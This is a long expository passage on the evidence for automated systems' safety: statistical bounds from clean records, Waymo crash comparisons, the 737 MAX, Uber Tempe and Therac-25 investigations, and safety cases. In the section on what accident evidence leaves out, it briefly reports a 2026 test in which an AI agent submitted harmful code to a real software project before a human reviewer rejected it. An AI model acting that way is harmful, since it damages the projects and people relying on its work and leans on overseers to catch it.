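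(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

If a system has run n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is 3/n per mile. If the true rate were higher than that, a record with no deaths would occur less than 5% of the time. After three million miles without a death, for example, the bound is one death per million miles, which is a very weak claim.

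US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure a rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 people would be expected to die over that distance.

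Less serious harm is much easier to assess. The injury rate in the same year was 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet did no worse.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

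*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and a good estimate of the failure rate requires far more than one failure.

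Fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experimental program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. The trend implied that the program would meet the aircraft target after the 23rd bug was removed, but finding that bug would take about 340,000 years of testing, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last.

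Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and only more failure-free running can show that this hasn't happened.

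Neither paper rejects statistical testing for modest targets, but both argue that the time available for testing limits what a record can support, however good the statistics are. Littlewood and Strigini add that other kinds of evidence raise this limit, but not enough for the strictest targets.

### Combining a clean record with earlier evidence

The figure of 275 million miles is calculated as if nothing were known about the car except how far it has driven. But its developers have also tested it on tracks and in simulation, analysed its hazards and perhaps built an earlier model that did well. Bayesian inference can include this evidence. It starts with a set of probabilities, called the prior, for the possible failure rates and updates them as the car drives more miles.

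Few people could defend a complete prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when failures are few or absent, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor may have made up. It proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what they can justify. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³" as an example of such a statement.

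Suppose an assessor wants to claim that a car causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and is already 80% confident that the rate is no more than a tenth of this, 0.109. In the worst case, the 80% sits at exactly 0.109 and the other 20% just above 1.09, where clean miles do the least to rule it out. After m hundred million miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

0.8e^(−0.109m) / (0.8e^(−0.109m) + 0.2e^(−1.09m))

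This gives 91% after 100 million miles and 95% after 159 million. The requirement changes a great deal with the assessor's starting confidence:

| Starting confidence that the rate is at most 0.109 | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1.09 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

The assessor must also start with a belief stronger than the claim. If they are 80% confident only that the rate is at most 1.09, then in the worst case all the probability lies just below and just above 1.09. Cars with those rates produce almost identical records, so the confidence stays at 80% no matter how far the fleet drives.

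Much of the proof under this method must therefore come from evidence gathered before deployment. One of the researchers behind it acknowledges in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove. A developer can still limit risk with the method by starting with a small fleet and expanding only as the clean record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that formalises this as "confidence bootstrapping".

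### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis now have long enough records to test some of these claims. Waymo, the largest US operator to publish its mileage, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an outside comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the regulator, whereas human drivers often don't report it at all. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They put 22% in that group, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

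A third comparison uses insurance claims. Waymo says the insurer Swiss Re led the work with Waymo's collaboration. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites the comparison's results.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
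| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% fewer (95% interval 60% to 75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Those with a nonfatal injury | 81% fewer (68% to 89%) |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Claims for injury | 92% fewer |

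The 95% reduction in serious crashes means about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is a small number, chance alone leaves a range of about 85% to 99% for the reduction, even if the human rate is exactly right.

The choice of human benchmark is a larger source of doubt. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises its benchmark by almost half. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and do not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, since city centres have more crashes per mile, but they make a big difference. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers by its own benchmark, while Teoh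 and colleagues' figures imply 76% fewer.

Both comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo may do better than this average without doing better than a careful driver. Researchers can't measure a crash rate for careful drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive, but they can compare Waymo with drivers of newer cars, a harder benchmark. Waymo's reduction in injury claims was only slightly smaller in that comparison, at 90% instead of 92%.

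Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. This can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by the same 82%.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, so average drivers would be expected to have 1.1 in 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but average drivers would also have none about a third of the time. At the same rate, average drivers would have about six in 271.3 million miles, and only a count of zero or one would be clearly lower. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it groups them with serious injuries.

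Even so, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers on these streets. The comparisons handle unreported crashes in different ways and reach the same conclusion. They are not fully independent, since outsiders rely on Waymo's mileage figures, but Waymo would have to overstate its mileage severalfold to produce differences this large.

The conclusion doesn't extend to other companies. US rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. This can show that a company's cars have an unusually large share of one type of crash, but not whether they crash often.

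Crash counts also miss other kinds of harm, such as the delay when a taxi blocks an ambulance. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and disruption to emergency services.

### The remote staff behind the cars

A driverless Waymo car can ask a remote agent for help when it encounters an ambiguous situation. Tangermann explains in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that the agent sees live video from the car and can suggest a lane or a path. According to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told a US senator that agents never drive the cars and that a car can reject their advice. A US-based team can make a stopped car move forward at 3 km/h, but has done this only in training.

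Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, at four centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Tangermann puts the fleet at several thousand cars, so there are dozens of cars for each agent. The agents respond to requests from the cars, which spares them constant monitoring, a task people do badly. But they can't help when a car makes an error that its software does not detect, because the car will not send a request.

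Waymo says an agent's advice arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average. As with drivers taking back control, the average gives little information about the slowest responses. The company's letter, as reported, and its safety data include no figures for how often agents are wrong or how often a car follows bad advice. Waymo also cites an outside audit that found the programme follows industry best practice, but this is evidence about procedures. Measuring the error rate would still require records of the agents' decisions.

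The crash rates include the effects of remote help, good and bad. They are evidence about the safety of the cars and agents together, at current staffing levels. They would not support a decision to halve the number of agents, and they may not cover a day when a power cut knocks out traffic lights across a city and hundreds of cars request help at once.

The regulator's data can't show how much of a system's safety comes from the automation and how much from its human operators. The data combine remote driving and remote assistance in one category, and Teoh and colleagues found that companies used it differently. Cruise, which has since stopped operating driverless cars, listed its driverless crashes as having a remote operator or assistant. Waymo also uses remote assistance, but it listed most of its driverless crashes as having no operator.

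### Cars that drivers supervise

The evidence for partly automated cars such as the Ford in San Antonio is much weaker. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites more than 2,400 crash reports made to the US regulator between July 2021 and November 2023 for cars with driver assistance, and nearly 340 for fully automated cars. These counts do not show which kind is safer, because many more people drive cars with driver assistance and the regulator does not collect those cars' mileage.

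Even with mileage data, a fair comparison would be difficult because drivers choose when to switch the automation on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, and drive equally far in both. Their overall rate is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A feature that people use only on motorways and that has no effect on safety would have a rate of one per million miles, and would appear to prevent 60% of crashes.

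Insurers have better evidence for features that intervene to prevent a crash while a person drives. Mazda's *New Study Shows Strong, Compounding Safety Benefits* (2026) reports an analysis by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS. Cars with the most comprehensive bundle of features, including automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention, had 39% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Injury claims were 21% lower, but this could be due to chance.

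These results don't apply to a car that steers itself for an hour while the driver watches. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that supervision brings different risks, such as fatigue and overreliance. The driverless record doesn't apply either, because it comes from cars that never depend on a passenger to brake.

### When a good record stops applying

The rule of 3/n assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but developers regularly change the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. If a fleet drives 30 million miles without a death before its next update, the upper bound on that version's death rate is ten per 100 million miles, about nine times the 2013 human rate.

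Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Pooling is a fair way to measure the harm the service has done so far. Using the pooled record to predict the safety of the next release requires assuming that the update makes nothing much worse. A developer could support that assumption with regression tests, and some newer Bayesian methods let a developer apply evidence from the old version to the new one if there are good grounds to think the new one is at least as safe.

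A move to a new place raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticises the habit of counting old miles fully or not at all, and proposes giving them partial weight. For example, a fleet might have driven 100 million miles without a death in one city and 10 million in a new one. If the old miles count for 30%, the fleet has the equivalent of 40 million miles in the new city, and the upper bound is 7.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The bound would be 30 with the new miles alone and 2.7 if all the old ones counted. The weight is a judgement, and sometimes it should be close to zero. Waymo's figures, for example, come from cities with hardly any snow, so they are little help in predicting how its cars would handle a blizzard.

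Drivers adapt to a supervised feature, so a record from its first months may not predict the crash rate a year later, even if the software and the roads stay the same.

Finally, people's interventions hide the automation's failures. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and its driver catches 99 of them. The record shows one crash. If the driver's catch rate falls to 95%, there are five crashes, although the car is no worse. Without a driver there would be 100, so anyone who used the first record to argue that the car no longer needed one would underestimate its crashes by a factor of 100.

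Developers can reduce this problem by recording each intervention and working out what would have happened without it, which Kalra and Paddock describe as normal practice in test driving. The answer depends on a simulation, and some interventions are made only for comfort. Similarly, a log of the damage done by an AI agent that asks for approval leaves out every harmful request that a reviewer rejected, and a developer who is thinking of removing the reviewer needs to count those as well.

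## What accident investigations show

Operating records show how many accidents happened but rarely why. Investigators work backwards from one accident using data recorders, camera footage and interviews. They often find that someone had judged the system safe by assuming its operator would notice a problem and respond correctly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Two sensors measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and a high reading from either could trigger MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

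According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed mistaken activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, the second-lowest of four levels of severity. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, correct it at once and follow the standard procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, which includes switching off the electric trim. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to assume this.

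Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a flight simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate any fault that could cause the movement. The pilots therefore did not face the distractions that a false sensor reading also causes: a shaking control column, which normally warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

Three airline crews then encountered the real fault. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again, and the flight landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes but did not fully correct the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people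 on board.

The FAA then ordered a flight manual change that told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew with the same kind of fault apparently switched it off, but the nose was already trimmed down and the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. The data suggest the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the crash killed 157 people.

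The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and that the FAA develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also wanted cockpit systems to show pilots which action matters most when several alerts occur together. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and stressed that it was not analysing the accident pilots' actions.

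The most obvious missing test was a simulator session with a false sensor reading. Boeing already had the simulator and pilots to run one. The Halden study of reactor crews showed that people can fail much more often when their instruments are misleading, so a test with only the simplest symptoms was weak evidence for the assumption.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automation was still in development, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes Uber's assumption that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take control in time.

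Uber had cameras pointed at its operators and could have checked whether they were attentive, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the footage. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip was a full 11.2-mile loop and none ended in a death, that record would only rule out rates above about five deaths per million miles, which is hundreds of times the average for human drivers.

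Uber had also removed other protections. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests because Volvo's radar and its own might interfere with each other. Uber's software would brake hard only if this could prevent a crash completely, and it first waited one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over.

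| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would normally have had the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determined that a collision was imminent |
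| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had reported seeing them.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the average takeover time in the pooled driving studies. The operator could therefore be a reliable fallback only if she noticed the pedestrian before the software recognised the danger, which required continuous attention to a car that usually drove itself without trouble. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 uninterrupted seconds on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road.

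After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a company-wide safety management system, and that Arizona require developers to explain how they will manage inattentive operators before it approves their tests.

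### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine was involved in six known massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993), which is based on court papers, government records and correspondence.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, independent devices that stopped the beam if the machine was set up dangerously. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justification.

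With fewer independent protections, safety depended more on operators stopping when they saw an error message. But the machine produced these messages often, and most were unrelated to patient safety. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 malfunctions of one type on some days. The messages, such as "MALFUNCTION 54", were also cryptic, and after many of them the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key.

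In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The machine delivered an overdose, stopped with the message "MALFUNCTION 54" and displayed a dose much lower than the one prescribed. The operator could not see or hear that the patient was hurt, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio link was broken. She pressed the key to continue, which gave him a second overdose, and he died five months later.

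AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. After a second patient received an overdose at the same hospital in April, the hospital's physicist and the operator found they could trigger the fault by typing the correction fast enough. Tests by someone who typed slowly would have missed it. Under pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration, AECL eventually added an independent hardware shut-off, made the messages clearer and stopped operators from simply continuing after a dose-related error.

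### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The remote agents who advise Waymo's driverless cars can also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

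The car had been right to stop, so in this case the human made the outcome worse. Investigators have not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. The video may have been unclear, or the agent may have been influenced by the four other vehicles that had already passed the bus. Waymo could measure this kind of error by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the real requests, so that agents would not know which were tests.

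Waymo had recalled its software the month before to correct the cars' behaviour around school buses. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that the US road safety regulator was examining whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. Updating the car's own perception would not be enough if the car still acted on a wrong answer from a person.

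### Separating evidence from hindsight

Almost any method can look as if it would have prevented a past accident, because the analyst now knows which of many assumptions was wrong. The evidence is better when someone gave a warning beforehand or recreated the conditions afterwards.

Sixteen years before the first 737 MAX crash, a study by the FAA and industry found no available method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The 2002 study, which the NTSB cites, also concluded that the industry needed better ways to determine how people respond to failures. A more realistic simulator test might not have led Boeing to change the design, because the test pilots might have coped, particularly if they were expecting a fault.

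The Tempe crash has the best reanalysis. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated it on a closed course with the same model of Volvo, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. With its standard emergency braking on, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time to avoid her. These results show that the disabled braking could have helped and that the operator's attention mattered, but not how often an operator would have been attentive.

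Bolton and colleagues showed that model checking can find a fault like the Therac-25's by searching a model of a similar radiotherapy machine, but they already knew about the Therac-25 accidents when they built the model. The Therac-20 is a better comparison. Leveson and Turner describe how a physicist in Chicago found the same software error in that machine. The error blew fuses instead of harming patients because hardware interlocks stopped the beam.

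The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the San Antonio crash. The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP now expects a driver monitor to detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period, and a glance at the road must last two seconds to reset the count. A monitor that met this standard would probably have classed him as distracted. It might not have prevented the crash, because he had already received two alerts and gone back to looking at the screen.

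### What accident evidence leaves out

An investigation can show that an assumption was wrong at least once, but not how often it is wrong. None of the three 737 MAX crews responded as Boeing had assumed, but they were not a random sample. Investigators studied these flights because two ended in crashes and the third was on one of the aircraft that crashed, and they would have been much less likely to study crews who dealt with a similar fault quickly. The result therefore does not imply, as it would for a random sample, with 95% confidence that at least 37% of crews would respond differently from the assumption.

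Accident investigations often miss successful rescues because they begin only after an accident. The Lion Air crew who landed safely are well known only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight, with a different crew. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 seemed to be a maintenance problem until someone connected them with the Therac-25 deaths. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a rescue that did become public. During a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent submitted harmful code to a real software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. Rescues like these can show what people notice and how they recover.

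Even failures can be hard to count or reconstruct. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the regulator's first investigation of the problem, cited one incident from a media report and none from the manufacturer. The Austin school district, whose buses can carry cameras that film passing vehicles, later documented 19 incidents. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have recorded BlueCruise's activity failed to capture the impact. NTSB says investigators needed Ford's help to establish that the feature was on.

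Accident reports also tend to give the most prominence to the last person who could have prevented the harm. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but its statement of the probable cause in Tempe begins with the operator's failure to watch the road and lists Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The operator belongs in that statement because she was streaming a show when she should have been watching. But all six recommendations went to Uber, government agencies and an association of state vehicle officials, because replacing one operator would have left the next with the same task and as little supervision.

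One way to correct for this is to ask whether another trained person in the same position would probably have done the same thing. The experience of the three 737 MAX crews suggests that the problem lay more in the assumption than in any one pilot. Before the Tempe crash, Uber could have investigated this question by reviewing the footage of its other operators.

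## Combining the evidence in a safety case, and doing it quickly

Boeing and Uber both relied on assumptions about operators that they had not tested properly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to state any such assumption in it as a claim and give evidence for that claim. *Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research Software* (2024) traces the idea to a series of serious accidents, starting with the one at Britain's Windscale nuclear site in the late 1950s. European safety engineers have used safety cases widely for more than 40 years.

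### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an observation, such as a test result. An argument explains why some evidence, or a set of smaller claims, justifies a larger claim. Together they form a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Many engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which claims are "goals" and argument steps are "strategies".

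In many safety cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter approach, in which the larger claim follows necessarily from the smaller ones wherever possible. This often requires an extra claim that the list of smaller ones is complete, and that claim needs its own evidence.

They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure of this, for evidence e and claim c, is

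weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The weight is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that would be about as likely whether or not the claim is true, and negative for evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer to judge the weight roughly as high, medium or low rather than give it a number.

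### A small safety case for a supervised car

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer wants to claim that its car, with a driver supervising, hits a stopped vehicle at most once per 50 million highway miles. The argument could rest on three smaller claims:

1. The car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle at most once per 500,000 miles.
2. When the car fails to brake, the driver will take over in time at least 99 times in 100.
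3. The car and driver do not hit stopped vehicles in any other way, such as the driver pressing the accelerator by mistake.

If all three are true, the main claim follows. The second is about drivers whose car has just failed to brake, so the argument does not depend on the car and the driver failing independently.

The claim that the driver will take over in time depends on four more:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Doubt that remains |
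|---|---|---|
| The driver is watching the road | Tests of the driver monitor, recordings from customers' cars | The monitor may count a brief glance as attention |
| The driver realises that the car will not brake | A model checker's search of the displays, hazard analysis, interviews with drivers | Drivers may hold a false belief that nobody thought to check |
| The driver responds soon enough | Experiments in simulators and on test tracks | Very slow drivers are rare, so a small experiment may include none |
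| The response avoids the crash | Braking calculations, recordings of real takeovers | The driver may brake too gently or steer into another car |

To meet the target, the failure rates for these four claims must add up to no more than 1%.

An experiment with 20 drivers would do little to establish this. Suppose all 20 take over in time. The chance of this result is 82% if drivers fail one time in 100, and 36% if they fail one time in 20, so the weight of the evidence is 0.39. With 100 drivers and no failures, the weight would be 0.97. The manufacturer would need about 300 drivers without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than one in 100.

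This assumes that people respond in the experiment as they would on the road. If the drivers expect a hazard, they may all brake whether or not the claim is true of ordinary driving. The weight of the evidence would then be zero, however many drivers took part.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not justify the claim, for example because the drivers expected a hazard. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a crash in which an inattentive driver got no alert.

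*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to deal with a defeater under Assurance 2.0. The developer can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove the problem, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and none of these works, the case fails. Under Assurance 2.0, developers propose their own thresholds for how much doubt is acceptable.

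The manufacturer could also make the system depend less on the driver. If better automatic braking cut the car's failures to one per five million miles, drivers could miss one in ten and the system would still meet the target. Testing about 30 drivers would then be enough if none of them missed a failure. But the remaining failures would probably be harder for drivers to catch, and drivers might watch a better car less closely, so the manufacturer would have to run the experiment with the improved car.

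### What the standards cover

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case should address, but developers can choose their methods. It does not cover the supervised car above, whose safety case depends much more on the driver.

Standards for human factors are less developed. Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, write that the next edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, refers to AI and cybersecurity more clearly but still contains little about human factors. Inge, Potiron and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of Human Factors into Complex System Safety*, argue that engineers should treat people as part of a system's design, not just as a possible cause of failure. They discuss IEC 63187, a draft standard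 that arose from concerns that existing standards were inadequate for complex systems.

### Checking assumptions about people throughout a system's life

A claim about drivers that is true at launch can become false within a year. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) propose a process for reassessing such claims for as long as the system is in use. They argue that wrong assumptions about how people interact with automation often lead to breakdowns, and that real use will invalidate some design assumptions.

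Their process uses two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how features of the design help people anticipate what will happen and stay in control in a range of scenarios. Analysts record each resulting claim with the conditions under which it holds. For the supervised car, a claim might be that drivers can tell when the car has not detected a stopped vehicle, if they can see the road and know that the car ignores stationary vehicles when it is going faster than 65 mph.

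The analysts repeat the process whenever they update the safety case. Between updates, they look for signs that a claim needs revising, such as customers' complaints that the car "suddenly" failed to brake. A crash report could be another sign, but by then the safety case has failed to prevent the harm. Diagrams can help people notice that an assumption is doubtful, but finding out how many drivers it is false for still requires measurements.

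### Why assurance is slow and why updates break it

Drafting and revising a safety case by hand can take several months. Collecting and reviewing the evidence can take much longer, since engineers must analyse hazards, recruit drivers and run tests, and reviewers must then understand the results. Formal proof of software has been slower still. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

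Frequent updates make this worse because each one can invalidate old evidence. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) gives the examples of a proof that relies on an interface that later changes and a test that no longer represents real use. If a driver experiment takes four months and the manufacturer updates the car every month, the results will always describe a version several releases old.

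It is also hard to tell which updates make earlier evidence out of date. An update might make the car steer more smoothly without changing the driver monitor. The monitor's software tests would still apply, but drivers may trust the smoother car more and look away for longer, so the evidence that they watch the road may no longer hold. User testing also has no clear end when developers keep retraining a system, whereas for traditional software, as Vatn and Myklebust note, it ended when the product was ready for release.

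### Ways to speed it up

Developers can start a safety case from a template that experts have already reviewed. Michael Wagner and Carmen Carlan developed one collection of templates, the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, over several years of work with the autonomous vehicle industry, as described in SCSC, the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing general theories, such as a theory of when a test is sound, separately from any one safety case so that others can review and reuse them. Developers who use a template don't have to design the argument, but they still need evidence that drivers of their particular car take over in time.

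**Automatic checks after each change.** *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) generates safety cases from a model of the system's design, a set of logical rules and the results of other formal analyses. If a rule requires two independent sensors and an engineer removes one from the design, the software can report that the argument no longer holds. Britto proposes a broader system that records what each claim depends on, identifies which evidence an update has made out of date and reruns only the necessary tests. If important evidence became invalid, the system would also restrict AI agents, for example by letting them prepare a change but not release it. Britto reports no measurements for this proposal. The system would also depend on someone having recorded that smoother steering could affect drivers' attention.

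**Monitoring in service.** Developers keep updating a dynamic safety case with data from use. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) studies the idea for collaborative robots, which work alongside people. It identifies measurements, called safety performance indicators, that show whether the claims in the case still hold, but notes that practical applications are scarce. Runtime assurance takes over in a dangerous moment, whereas these indicators show when the reasons for allowing the system into service may no longer be valid.

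A useful indicator has to change before people are hurt. In the invented example, a fleet driving ten million miles a month would have 20 braking failures a month but only one crash every five months. Crash counts would take years to show that drivers had become twice as likely to miss a failure. Late braking and long glances away from the road are much more common than crashes, so a rise in either could give an earlier warning.

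The US defence research agency DARPA set up the Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme to automate the assessment of evidence, so that certifiers could quickly determine whether a system's risk was acceptable. In one ARCOS project, *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence at each stage of software design, from requirements to code, and stores it in a shared database. CLARISSA, a set of tools from another project, translates the statements in a safety case into logical rules so that software can check the reasoning (*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, 2024). Such a check could catch a claim about driving at 75 mph that rests on tests at 50 mph, if the translation preserves both speeds.

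### Safety cases drafted by language models

Language models can write text that looks like a safety case in minutes. Whether they can get the content right is harder to measure.

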